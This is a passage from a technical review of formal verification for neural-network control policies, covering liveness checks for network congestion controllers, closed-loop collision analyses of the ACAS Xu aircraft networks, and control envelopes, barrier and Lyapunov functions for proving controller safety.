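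Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve's results reflect its reward, which penalises stalling heavily. The policy learned to avoid stalls, but the reward did less to encourage the use of spare capacity. They also checked Aurora during its seven training episodes. The two rules that the final network passed already held after the first episode, and the other two did not hold at any point. More training of the same kind would probably not have made the network satisfy them.

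The results apply to modified versions of the three systems. The team retrained Aurora with ReLU units and made the other two systems deterministic, because whiRL can't handle Aurora's original activation function or policies that choose at random. The team calls its numerical limits, such as the 1 per cent for delays, fairly ad hoc.

### A proof that contradicts a counterexample

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tool to prove liveness for endless runs as well. whiRL 2.0 searches for *k* states in a row that are not good, starting from any state. If it proves that none exist, any *k* states in a row must include a good one, so no run can go on forever without reaching a good state. With *k* = 5, they proved in about four and a half hours that Aurora always eventually lowers its rate if heavy losses continue.

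They also proved, with k = 2 and in a few seconds, that Aurora always eventually raises its rate on an idle network. whiRL had reported the opposite, a two-step cycle in which Aurora lowers its rate to the minimum and stays there. Such a cycle contains two states in a row that are not good, which the later search ruled out, so the two results can't both be right for the same network and property. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) reports that whiRL's developers have confirmed a mistake in their papers, caused by a wrongly encoded Aurora property. This may explain the contradiction, but until someone settles it, the violation whiRL reported is weak evidence against Aurora.

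Such mistakes are easier to make in queries about sequences, because the engineer also has to write the starting condition, the links and the cycle. If the verifier reports a violation, the engineer can run the network on each observation in turn and check that the steps fit together. A mistaken proof is harder to notice because there is no example to run.

### Choosing one robot policy out of 780

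Amir and colleagues used both types of property to select a policy for their TurtleBot. Besides the collision checks described earlier, they wrote loop rules that forbid endless turning on the spot, linking copies of the network as in the worked example.

The collision checks alone ruled out all but 28 of the 780 policies. Amir and colleagues report that 778 policies failed at least one check once checks for loops were included, so 26 of those 28 could get stuck turning. Checks of single decisions would not have ruled out these 26.

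To choose between the last two policies, the team compared how closely each approached obstacles and preferred the one that went closer, since a policy that keeps too far away takes longer routes.

About 9.6 per cent of the queries timed out. This hardly affects the number of rejected policies, because at most two more could have failed. The team counted a violation only if the bad action won by a set margin, so a policy that passed may still choose that action when two scores are nearly equal. As with collisions, the team rejected a policy if it found a single looping input, which is a reasonable way to choose between policies when at least one passes.

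### Temporal logic

Cycles and bad states are enough for the rules above, but some rules depend on the order of events. Engineers can write these in linear temporal logic, the language already mentioned for shields. Its main operators are G for "always from now on", F for "at some point from now on", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Three of the earlier rules become:

- G ¬(close on the right ∧ turn right), for "never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right";
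- F (at target), for "eventually reach the target";
- G (G idle → F raise), for "whenever the network stays idle from now on, raise the rate at some point".

To check a formula, a program translates it into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and tracks what has happened so far. For "never take the same action three times in a row", the automaton must store the last action and whether the robot has just repeated it. The program then combines the automaton with a model of the policy and its environment, and searches the combination for a run that breaks the rule. Marzari and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system, which makes this approach impractical for long runs or policies with many inputs.

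### Why longer sequences cost more

Each extra step adds another copy of the network. If one copy has *n* ReLU units, *t* copies have t·n, and the worst-case number of combinations rises from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n). The robot networks of Amir and colleagues have 32 units, which allow about 4 billion combinations. Two copies allow about 2 × 10¹⁹, and the twelve copies needed for a full circle allow about 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

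Actual running times grow less steeply but still limit what engineers can check. For Aurora's liveness rule about heavy losses, whiRL took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. From k = 9, it reached the 24-hour limit. Eight steps cover less than a second for a robot that makes ten decisions per second.

The links between copies help by ruling out most combinations of inputs. Aurora's input is a sliding window, so each new observation adds one set of statistics and drops the oldest. In a two-step cycle, the history must alternate between two sets, as in x, y, x, y. The next observation contains the same sets in the opposite order, so six numbers determine both 30-number inputs. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a check takes. Pensieve's network has 384 neurons and Aurora's 48, but Pensieve's check at k = 8 took only about an hour.

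Another approach avoids the copies by computing a region that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. These regions usually also include states the system can't reach, and Marzari and colleagues point out that this excess grows with the number of steps. After enough steps, a region may include a collision that could not actually happen. The next section describes how researchers have applied this approach to the aircraft networks.

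### Policies with memory

All the policies so far make the same decision whenever they receive the same input. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a set of numbers that it carries from one step to the next and updates with each observation. This state can store information about an obstacle that is no longer in view, or about a recent turn, which might help a robot escape from a loop. The two-step check would then not be enough to prove a loop, because the hidden state may have changed by the time the robot sees the same scene again. The query must also require the hidden state to repeat.

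Memory complicates rules about single decisions too. "Never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right" describes the sensor readings, but the same readings can lead to different decisions depending on the hidden state. Marzari and colleagues therefore define a violation with both, where *h* is the hidden state, *o* is the current observation and *Y* is the set of unsafe outputs:

the policy violates the rule ⇔ there is an h ∈ H\* such that f(h, o) ∈ Y

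H\* contains only feasible hidden states, those that some real history of observations and actions can produce. Suppose a robot's memory consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if its last turn was left, the second is 1 if its last turn was right, and otherwise they are 0. They can never both be 1, but if the engineer lets each number range from 0 to 1, the verifier may report a violation at (1, 1).

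In a trained network, the hidden numbers have no such obvious meaning, and the feasible set depends on how the policy itself behaves. One method divides the hidden state into a finite number of cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the size of the memory. Splitting the range of each of 64 hidden numbers into ten parts, for example, would produce 10⁶⁴ cells. Other methods track the reachable states over time. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this assumes complete knowledge of a deterministic environment, which is rare when a policy sees only part of its surroundings. Marzari and colleagues conclude that even with a reliable test for whether a hidden state is feasible, computing all the unsafe ones exactly would be intractable. They suggest probabilistic guarantees when a worst-case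 proof is impractical.

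## Does satisfying every property make the whole system safe?

The ACAS Xu networks are a good test because both the rules and the aircraft's motion are simple enough to analyse. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 are open-loop, meaning each concerns a single run of a network. A collision depends on how the network and the aircraft it steers, together called the closed loop, behave over a minute or more, during which the system issues a new advisory every second. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes closed-loop verification as often even harder than open-loop verification.

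### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues had three aims. The system should not give unnecessary turning advisories, its alerts should be consistent within each region of inputs, and it should not give strong alerts when the aircraft are still a long time from losing their vertical separation. They didn't assign each property to an aim, but their descriptions suggest this grouping:

| Aim | Property | Networks | Result |
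|---|---|---|---|
| No unnecessary turns | 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| | 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| | 6. If the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead, advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
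| | 10. If the intruder is at least 36,000 feet away, advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| Consistent alerts | 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| | 4. If the intruder is straight ahead and flying the same way but more slowly, never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| | 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
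| | 9. If the intruder is nearby, advise "strong left", even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved |
| No strong alerts when vertical separation is far from being lost | 7. Never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| | 8. After "weak left", advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

That makes 171 checks, with 130 proofs, 36 violations and five timeouts. Checking property 6 on its one network took 50 hours. Property 8's failure was the real error mentioned earlier, where the network disagreed with the lookup table.

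Bauer-Marquart and colleagues later listed the network for property 7 among those known to break it, so the 2017 check timed out before finding a violation that exists. They list 33 networks that break property 2, not 35, because rounding errors had produced false counterexamples for the other two. The annual verification competition now runs 186 checks, including the first four properties on all 45 networks. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition uses equivalent versions of some of these networks that are harder to verify. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers rewrote the networks because many older problems had become too easy or too hard to reveal differences between modern tools.

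### How little the rules cover

Six of the ten properties concern an intruder that is far away or still well separated vertically. Their main purpose is to prevent nuisance alerts rather than collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review by Katz (a different Katz), Moss and colleagues, explains that such alerts can distract pilots and make them trust the system less.

Only properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 concern a nearby intruder, and two of these apply too late to help. Property 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 feet at the same altitude. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, so it has already happened by the time property 5 applies.

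Property 3 covers two aircraft flying almost directly at each other from 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. If the two are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

In the encounters Property 4 covers, the aircraft will catch up with the slower one ahead in 3 to 9 seconds, so a turn can still help in some of them. However, the rule applies only when both aircraft have exactly the same heading, so it stops applying after one second of a weak turn, when their headings differ by 1.5 degrees. The next advisory may turn the aircraft back onto its old heading. At 1,000 feet per second, the two turns together would move it sideways by about 26 feet.

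Property 9 is the only one that requires a turn in a particular direction while there is still time for the turn to work. It applies to one of the 45 networks and to aircraft flying at no more than 150 feet per second.

Most inputs fall under none of the ten properties. At equal altitude, after "clear of conflict", the system uses a network to which properties 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply. Together, the preconditions of these five cover about 0.07 per cent of that network's input volume. For the other four networks used at equal altitude, the share is about 0.02 per cent. Property 7 is an exception, because it covers every input to its one network. Volume doesn't measure how often a situation occurs, but with shares this small, the system can easily spend a whole encounter outside every property's precondition.

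### Working backwards from a collision

One way to analyse the closed loop is to work forwards from a set of starting states, using the regions of possible states described in the previous section. Bak and Tran (2022) report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that earlier teams had applied this method to the aircraft networks only for specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. A simplified system called HorizontalCAS was easier to analyse. Researchers proved it safe with the two aircraft at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, though the proof took 227 hours of processor time.

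Bak and Tran started from the collisions instead. They gave the system favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that only flies straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would have to cope with pilot delays and manoeuvring intruders too, but it should at least be safe without them. The method has five steps:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small pieces according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or approaching it. The first attempt used 1,267,200 pieces.
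2. For each piece, calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which a network would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.
5. If a chain of states reaches that distance, replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, use a finer grid and search again.

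Rounding makes it possible to analyse a network by running it on a finite list of inputs, so the method works for any network size or layer type. The network can have only a few input variables, because the grid grows quickly with each one added. Stepping back in time is also easy here, because the aircraft's motion under a fixed advisory follows linear equations that can be solved exactly in reverse. For neural-network controllers in general, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly, and uses approximations instead.

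Bak and Tran proved that refining the grid eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real collision in the original one. With the coarsest grid (steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees), the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The original networks then produced the same collision without rounding.

### Four encounters

In the most worrying encounter, the system steers the aircraft into danger. The aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second when an intruder approaches from behind on the left at 1,100 feet per second. If the aircraft flew straight on, the intruder would cross behind it and overtake on the right, about 4,250 feet away. But when the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for 54 seconds, which turns the aircraft by almost 90 degrees and brings it back into the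 intruder's path, until the two are only 254 feet apart.

None of the ten properties applies at any point in this encounter. The aircraft is too slow for the first four, the intruder is too fast for property 5, the intruder's heading rules out property 6, and the other four concern networks that the system doesn't use at equal altitude. Engineers could therefore retrain the networks to obey all ten properties without changing any advisory here.

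The broader rule from 2021, which forbids turning towards a close intruder, would at least apply, because the intruder is behind on the right and the aircraft is turning right for most of the manoeuvre. But if "close" meant within 10,000 feet, the rule would take effect only nine seconds before the near collision. By then, even a continuous strong left turn would let the intruder pass within 400 feet. A useful distance limit would have to depend on both aircraft's speeds.

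In another encounter, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and a much faster intruder approaches from ahead on the left. The system advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the two still end up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that it can turn earlier, but the system also chose too weak a turn. Under their equations of motion, a strong turn in either direction, started at the same moment and held, would have kept the aircraft at least 2,500 feet from the intruder's path.

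In the third encounter, a fast aircraft, flying at 964 feet per second, is 75 seconds from losing its vertical separation. When that separation runs out, the horizontal distance is 498.5 feet, which counts as a near collision by less than 2 feet. Bak and Tran note that the aircraft could apparently have avoided this if it had not kept turning right in the last few seconds.

The fourth encounter has a slower intruder, at 390 feet per second, and reveals a probable cause. Bearings of −180 and +180 degrees both mean that the intruder is directly behind the aircraft. A few seconds before the near collision, the bearing given to the network jumps from one value to the other, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right even though the physical situation has barely changed. An open-loop rule could catch this fault by requiring the same advisory at both values, although checking it would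 require comparing two runs of the network.

### Where the system is safe, and what simulations miss

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was no longer safe, and refining the grid led them to the third encounter.

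The safe range is narrow for a system meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards. Even the lower end of that range is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than most airliners cruise. The proof also covers only the version with rounded inputs, so an engineer relying on it would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft's software. The proof checks for collisions only once a second, and at these speeds two aircraft flying at each other can cross the whole 500-foot danger zone in half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

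They also tested how well random simulation would have found the problem. They ran 1.5 million encounters, as many as in earlier certification work, and repeated this a hundred times. They used the same ideal conditions as before and drew the starting states evenly from the full operating range.

| | Aircraft at the same altitude | Vertical separation changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average near collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
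| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated near collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When both aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations would have been enough to show that the system was unsafe, though only about one run in 88,000 ended in a near collision. When their vertical separation was changing, about 13 out of 14 such batches would probably have found no near collisions. Simulation was also misleading about which encounters were dangerous. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no near collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

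The earlier certification simulations were more realistic, with sensor noise and manoeuvres drawn from recorded flights. They estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, but could not show whether the noise or the system was responsible. Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions, so noise cannot explain any near collision in their analysis.

### Were the rules meant to prove safety?

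Katz and colleagues didn't offer the ten properties as a proof of safety. They suggested combining their method with an analysis of safe regions to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran's results are therefore consistent with the 2017 work, but they contradict the view that passing every check is evidence that the aircraft will stay apart.

The properties are harder to defend as necessary conditions, which any safe system would have to meet. Most networks break property 2 in a way that engineers judged acceptable. Property 1 limits a score without determining the advisory. At equal altitude, a network that broke property 3 would do no worse than one that obeyed it, because the two aircraft pass within 200 feet either way. Properties 4 and 9 come closest to being necessary, because a wrong advisory in the situations they cover can cause a near collision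 that a right one would prevent.

The evidence better supports using the properties as indicators than as guarantees of safety. In the 2021 comparison, a policy that obeyed all 15 standard properties gave few wrong advisories, although nobody simulated the resulting flights. Checking property 8 also revealed a real error, so open-loop checks are sensible for rejecting faulty networks before a more demanding closed-loop analysis. But a network that passes still needs that analysis, because the tail chase shows how much can go wrong where no rule applies.

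Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. No system can guarantee separation from a faster intruder that is trying to collide, so engineers judge safety by comparing the risk with and without the system. By that standard, a system can be well worth having even if it fails in some encounters. The 2025 review reports an estimate that TCAS, the system now required on large passenger aircraft, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft has it.

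Bak and Tran point out that a system can score well on this measure overall and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. In the tail chase, the system causes a collision rather than failing to prevent one. An average risk figure would hide this fault unless engineers also counted the collisions that the system caused.

### Closed-loop work since 2022

Researchers have since turned the whole encounter into a standard test problem. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, proposed ten closed-loop properties for an intruder at the same altitude. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) added more test problems in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* and used random simulations to estimate how close each is to the boundary between safe and unsafe. They also published simulation code, including a version with the flight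 dynamics of an F-16 fighter.

No proof that the original 45 networks are safe in closed loop seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Such a proof is impossible for their full operating range because the networks do allow some collisions. General methods have continued to develop. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, tests its method on controllers such as a cruise control network with five layers of 20 units. ACAS Xu is harder to verify because it switches between 45 larger networks and has a very large set of starting states.

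Another option is to change the system. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combine a neural network with a small lookup table. Engineers run the network on every point of the original table's grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Christensen and colleagues built this for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97 per cent of the points, and the small table corrected the rest.

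The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, which is a much stronger result than passing ten selected rules. The guarantee doesn't necessarily extend to the continuous values between those points. An earlier version of the method covered continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with no vertical separation left. The method also assumes that the original table is correct. If the table contained a turn into an intruder's path, the combined system would reproduce it, and only an analysis of how the aircraft moves could reveal the mistake.

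## Can a property be derived that does guarantee safety?

Engineers can derive such a property from the equations of motion. They prove which actions keep the machine safe in each state, then require the network to choose only from those. A verifier still checks one decision at a time, but its proof holds for a journey of any length. The ACAS Xu rules, by contrast, were written before anyone examined how the aircraft would move.

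The control envelope is the set of actions permitted in each state, and it comes with a proof that the system stays safe whichever of them the controller takes. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) point out in *CESAR* that one such proof works for many controllers. The envelope covers only safety, so within it each controller can pursue its own goals, such as comfort or low fuel use.

### Following another car

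Suppose a car is catching up with a slower one that keeps a constant speed. The gap is *d* and the closing speed is *v*. The faster car can brake at up to *B*. It chooses an acceleration *a* at least every *T* seconds and holds it until the next choice.

If the car brakes fully from now on, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before the closing speed reaches zero. A collision is therefore avoidable only while:

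d > v²/(2B)

This condition is the invariant, a condition that remains true as long as the controller stays within the envelope. To find the permitted actions, the engineer works out what is left after one interval. The gap has shrunk by vT + aT²/2 and the closing speed is now v + aT. The car must still have room to brake from that speed, so the envelope permits an acceleration *a* only if:

d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

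With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared and half a second between decisions, the required gaps are:

| Action | Used up before the next decision | Needed to brake afterwards | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5.25 m | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |
| Coast | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| Brake fully | 4.375 m | 5.625 m | 10 m |

The derived property has a separate limit for "close" for each action, whereas a hand-written rule has a single limit. At 12 metres, for example, the car must brake at about 2.9 metres per second squared or harder.

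Full braking requires exactly the gap in the invariant, and the algebra gives the same result for any speed. So whenever the invariant holds, the car has at least one permitted action. Any permitted action preserves the invariant until the next decision, when the same argument applies again. By induction, the car never collides, however long the trip. (If hard braking makes the gap start growing again before the interval ends, the smallest gap comes partway through, and the formula needs an extra condition.)

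For more complicated machines, engineers may have to compute the possible states numerically, which works only for a limited time ahead. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, a 2025 paper on control envelopes, uses the same induction to avoid this limit. If every run that starts in the invariant stays safe for one interval and ends in the invariant, the engineer has to compute only that interval.

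### An exact meaning for "irrational"

Kabra and colleagues derive the same formula for a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track. Their tool, CESAR, works out the conditions automatically by treating control as a game. The controller chooses when to accelerate and brake, and an opponent trying to cause an accident makes the remaining choices, such as how soon the next decision comes. The best possible invariant contains every state from which the controller can avoid an accident forever, whatever the opponent does. The best possible envelope permits every action that keeps the system in one of those states.

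An irrational decision can now be defined precisely as an action that gives up a safety guarantee the controller still had. For example, if the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared with a gap of 15 metres, half a second later it has 9.75 metres left but needs 12.1 metres to brake. Jain and colleagues use the same boundary to define a fault.

This definition meets most of the earlier conditions for calling a violation a mistake. The forbidden action gives up safety, and a better one is always available because Kabra and colleagues require every state in the invariant to have at least one permitted action. The remaining condition, that the policy's inputs reveal the danger, may not hold. For example, a network that receives the distance but not the closing speed lacks the information to determine whether 15 metres is enough.

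The definition works only if the envelope is as permissive as possible. For the train, braking forever is the best strategy, so CESAR finds the complete invariant by considering that strategy alone. Other systems have to switch between actions to stay safe, and a search that allows too few switches misses some safe states. An action that violates the resulting envelope has not been proved safe, but it may still be safe.

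The definition doesn't apply outside the invariant. If another car cuts in 8 metres ahead while the closing speed is 10 metres per second, no action can prevent a collision in this model. Braking is still the sensible choice because it reduces the impact, but the envelope can't express that preference.

### From the envelope to the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn an envelope into a property for a verifier. Their method, VerSAILLE, has five steps:

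1. An engineer describes the controller and the physics in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control continuous motion. The controller in this description may take any action in the envelope.
2. With KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs, the engineer proves that this system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof supplies the invariant.
3. A method called ModelPlex derives a monitor formula from the envelope. Given the current state and a proposed action, the formula is true only if the envelope permits that action.
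4. VerSAILLE combines the two into a query, which asks for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's action fails the monitor formula.
5. A verifier searches for such a state.

For the car, the query is:

d > v²/(2B) ∧ a = f(d, v) ∧ d ≤ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

This is an ordinary behavioural property in negated form, with the invariant as the precondition and the monitor formula as the postcondition. The query involves only a single step and does not simulate the car, because the proof in step 2 already covers the car's motion.

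By the central theorem, if a sound verifier finds no solution to the query, the safety proof for the envelope also holds for the network in closed loop, without a time limit. To prove this, Teuber and colleagues construct a program in the logic that behaves exactly like the network. If the query has no solution, the envelope permits every action that this program takes from a state satisfying the invariant. Each step therefore preserves the invariant, and the earlier induction still applies. The theorem covers networks with most common activation functions, although the team's software handles only ReLU units.

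An engineer can also restrict the check to the range of inputs the network trained on. The guarantee then covers a run only while its inputs stay within that range.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* explains that the monitor formula can also drive a shield, which switches to a fallback controller when the network proposes a forbidden action. This works even for networks too large to verify. However, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the fallback and main controllers can interfere with each other and stop the machine from reaching its goal. Their team at Johns Hopkins therefore began checking collision avoidance networks directly, using a proof about which states are still safe to narrow the range of inputs they had to check.

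### Why the property is nonlinear, and how Mosaic splits it

The car's query contains *v*², and expanding (*v* + *aT*)² adds *a*² and *av*, so the query multiplies the network's inputs and outputs by themselves and by each other. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions. They are also designed for a simple arrangement of "and" and "or", but a monitor formula can nest them many levels deep.

Mosaic, the second part of the work by Teuber and colleagues, breaks such a query into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle. It begins by adding linear approximations to each nonlinear condition. For speeds from 0 to 100, for example, it could replace the curve d ≥ v²/(2B) with two flat steps:

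- d ≥ 50²/(2B) for speeds up to 50;
- d ≥ 100²/(2B) for speeds above 50.

Any state that satisfies the steps also satisfies the curve, but some states satisfy only the curve. If B is 100, a car with a closing speed of 51 needs a gap of about 13 to satisfy the curve and 50 to satisfy the upper step. States that satisfy only the curve need to be examined more closely later.

Next, Mosaic divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions and collects all the unsafe outputs for each region in one linear query, so a verifier has to analyse the network only once per region. For one aircraft network, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

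The verifier returns every region that contains a counterexample to the linear query. Some of these are false alarms caused by the approximation. Within each region the network behaves as a single linear function plus a constant, so a general-purpose solver can substitute that function for the network and test the original, nonlinear condition exactly. This problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs. Because of the exact test, Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists.

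Teuber and colleagues tried the method on networks for the car-following task. One with four layers of 64 units output an unsafe action for about 3 per cent of inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. They retrained it, starting about 13 per cent of the runs in the regions Mosaic had found, and repeated this once. The new network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a simple emergency brake could take over.

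Checking the retrained network took 124 seconds. The team also tried four tools that follow the closed loop forwards in time. Only one of them proved anything, namely that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009 per cent of the states, and that took 711 seconds. None of six general-purpose solvers could settle the query by itself. (The paper's model and its query use opposite signs for acceleration, so anyone who reuses the formulas should derive them again.)

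Checking a derived property can give a very different result from testing. One network steered an airship for 30,000 steps in random wind without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions cause trouble only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

### Vertical collision avoidance

The most demanding test was on VCAS, the collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that researchers had already proved for such manoeuvres. They checked eight networks, each with six layers of 45 units, covering every previous advisory except "clear of conflict".

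The check assumed that the intruder flies level. It covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, climb and descent rates of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until a near collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | – | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | – | 0.28 h |
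| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 0.04 h | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 0.08 h | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 0.97 h | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 0.36 h | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 1.39 h | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 0.53 h | 4.45 h |

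In one encounter, the system has already told the pilot to climb when it reverses its advice. The aircraft descends and comes dangerously close to the intruder six seconds later. The encounter starts inside the invariant, so a safe advisory was available and the network's choice was irrational in the exact sense. The region counts don't show how common such errors are in flight.

The two proofs establish only a limited form of safety. They ignore "clear of conflict", the advisory that there is no danger, so they don't rule out a collision after a network wrongly issues it. Two of the hand-written ACAS Xu properties forbid that kind of mistake, which is a good reason to keep such rules alongside a derived one. Each new advisory also determines which network is used next, so the system can switch from a safe network to one of the six unsafe ones. When the intruder was climbing or descending,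 a partial search found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well.

The approximate check alone would not have proved the "do not climb" network safe. It returned false counterexamples, which the exact test then eliminated.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Control engineers have another way to describe a set of safe states. A barrier function *h* assigns each state a number that is at least 0 where the state is safe and negative elsewhere. To prove that the system never leaves the safe set, it is enough to show that *h* can't fall too quickly as it approaches 0:

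rate of change of h ≥ −α · h, wherever h ≥ 0

The positive constant α determines how quickly the system may approach the boundary. The rate of change depends on the network's action, so the inequality can serve as a postcondition.

For the car, h = d − v²/(2B) is a natural choice, and its rate of change is −(v/B)·(a + B). With a gap of 15 metres and the same speed and brakes as before, *h* is 5 and the condition becomes:

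a ≤ 2.5α − 5

If α is 1, the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder. If α is 2, it may coast, and if α is 3, it may accelerate at up to 2.5. The last case conflicts with the envelope, which requires 17.35 metres even for an acceleration of 2. The barrier condition assumes the controller can correct its action at every instant, while the envelope allows for half a second between decisions. If an engineer ignored this difference, the car could crash even though the barrier condition had been proved.

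A Lyapunov function *V* is meant to show that a system reaches its goal. It is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it has to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state)

If κ is 0.1, *V* falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. A barrier function would accept a car that brakes to a halt and never moves again, while a Lyapunov function could show that the car settles at a chosen following distance.

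| Approach | Precondition | Postcondition | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control envelope | The invariant holds | The action preserves safety until the next decision | The system never becomes unsafe |
| Barrier function | h is at least 0 | h doesn't fall faster than α · h | The system never leaves the safe set |
| Lyapunov function | V is below a chosen limit | V shrinks by the fraction κ, and the next state is within the checked region | The system stays in the set and approaches its goal |

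*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check these conditions with α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but the set where *h* is at least 0 is usually curved. The engineer therefore draws a box around the set and uses the verifier to prove that, for every state in the box, either *h* is negative or the condition holds. The verifier treats the network, the physics and *h* as one formula. It computes a linear lower bound for this formula and, like ProVe, splits the box wherever the bound is too loose. It can handle products and sines directly, so it doesn't need Mosaic's separate treatment of nonlinear conditions.

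Unpredictable forces such as wind can be extra inputs if the engineer can state a limit on them. The verifier then has to prove the condition for every state and every disturbance within that limit.

Someone still has to find a suitable function. For the car, the stopping distance suggests one. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to represent *h* or *V*, and the verifier then has to analyse both networks together. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such certificates shift the burden of verification instead of removing it, and that they add assumptions about the system. Training can make the check easier. Li and colleagues used the verifier's bounds as a training objective, and for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor drone, the resulting model took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

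### What every such guarantee assumes

All these proofs depend on the physical model. The car-following envelope assumes that the car in front never changes speed. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the closing speed is zero, so the envelope lets the second car coast at any distance, even one metre.

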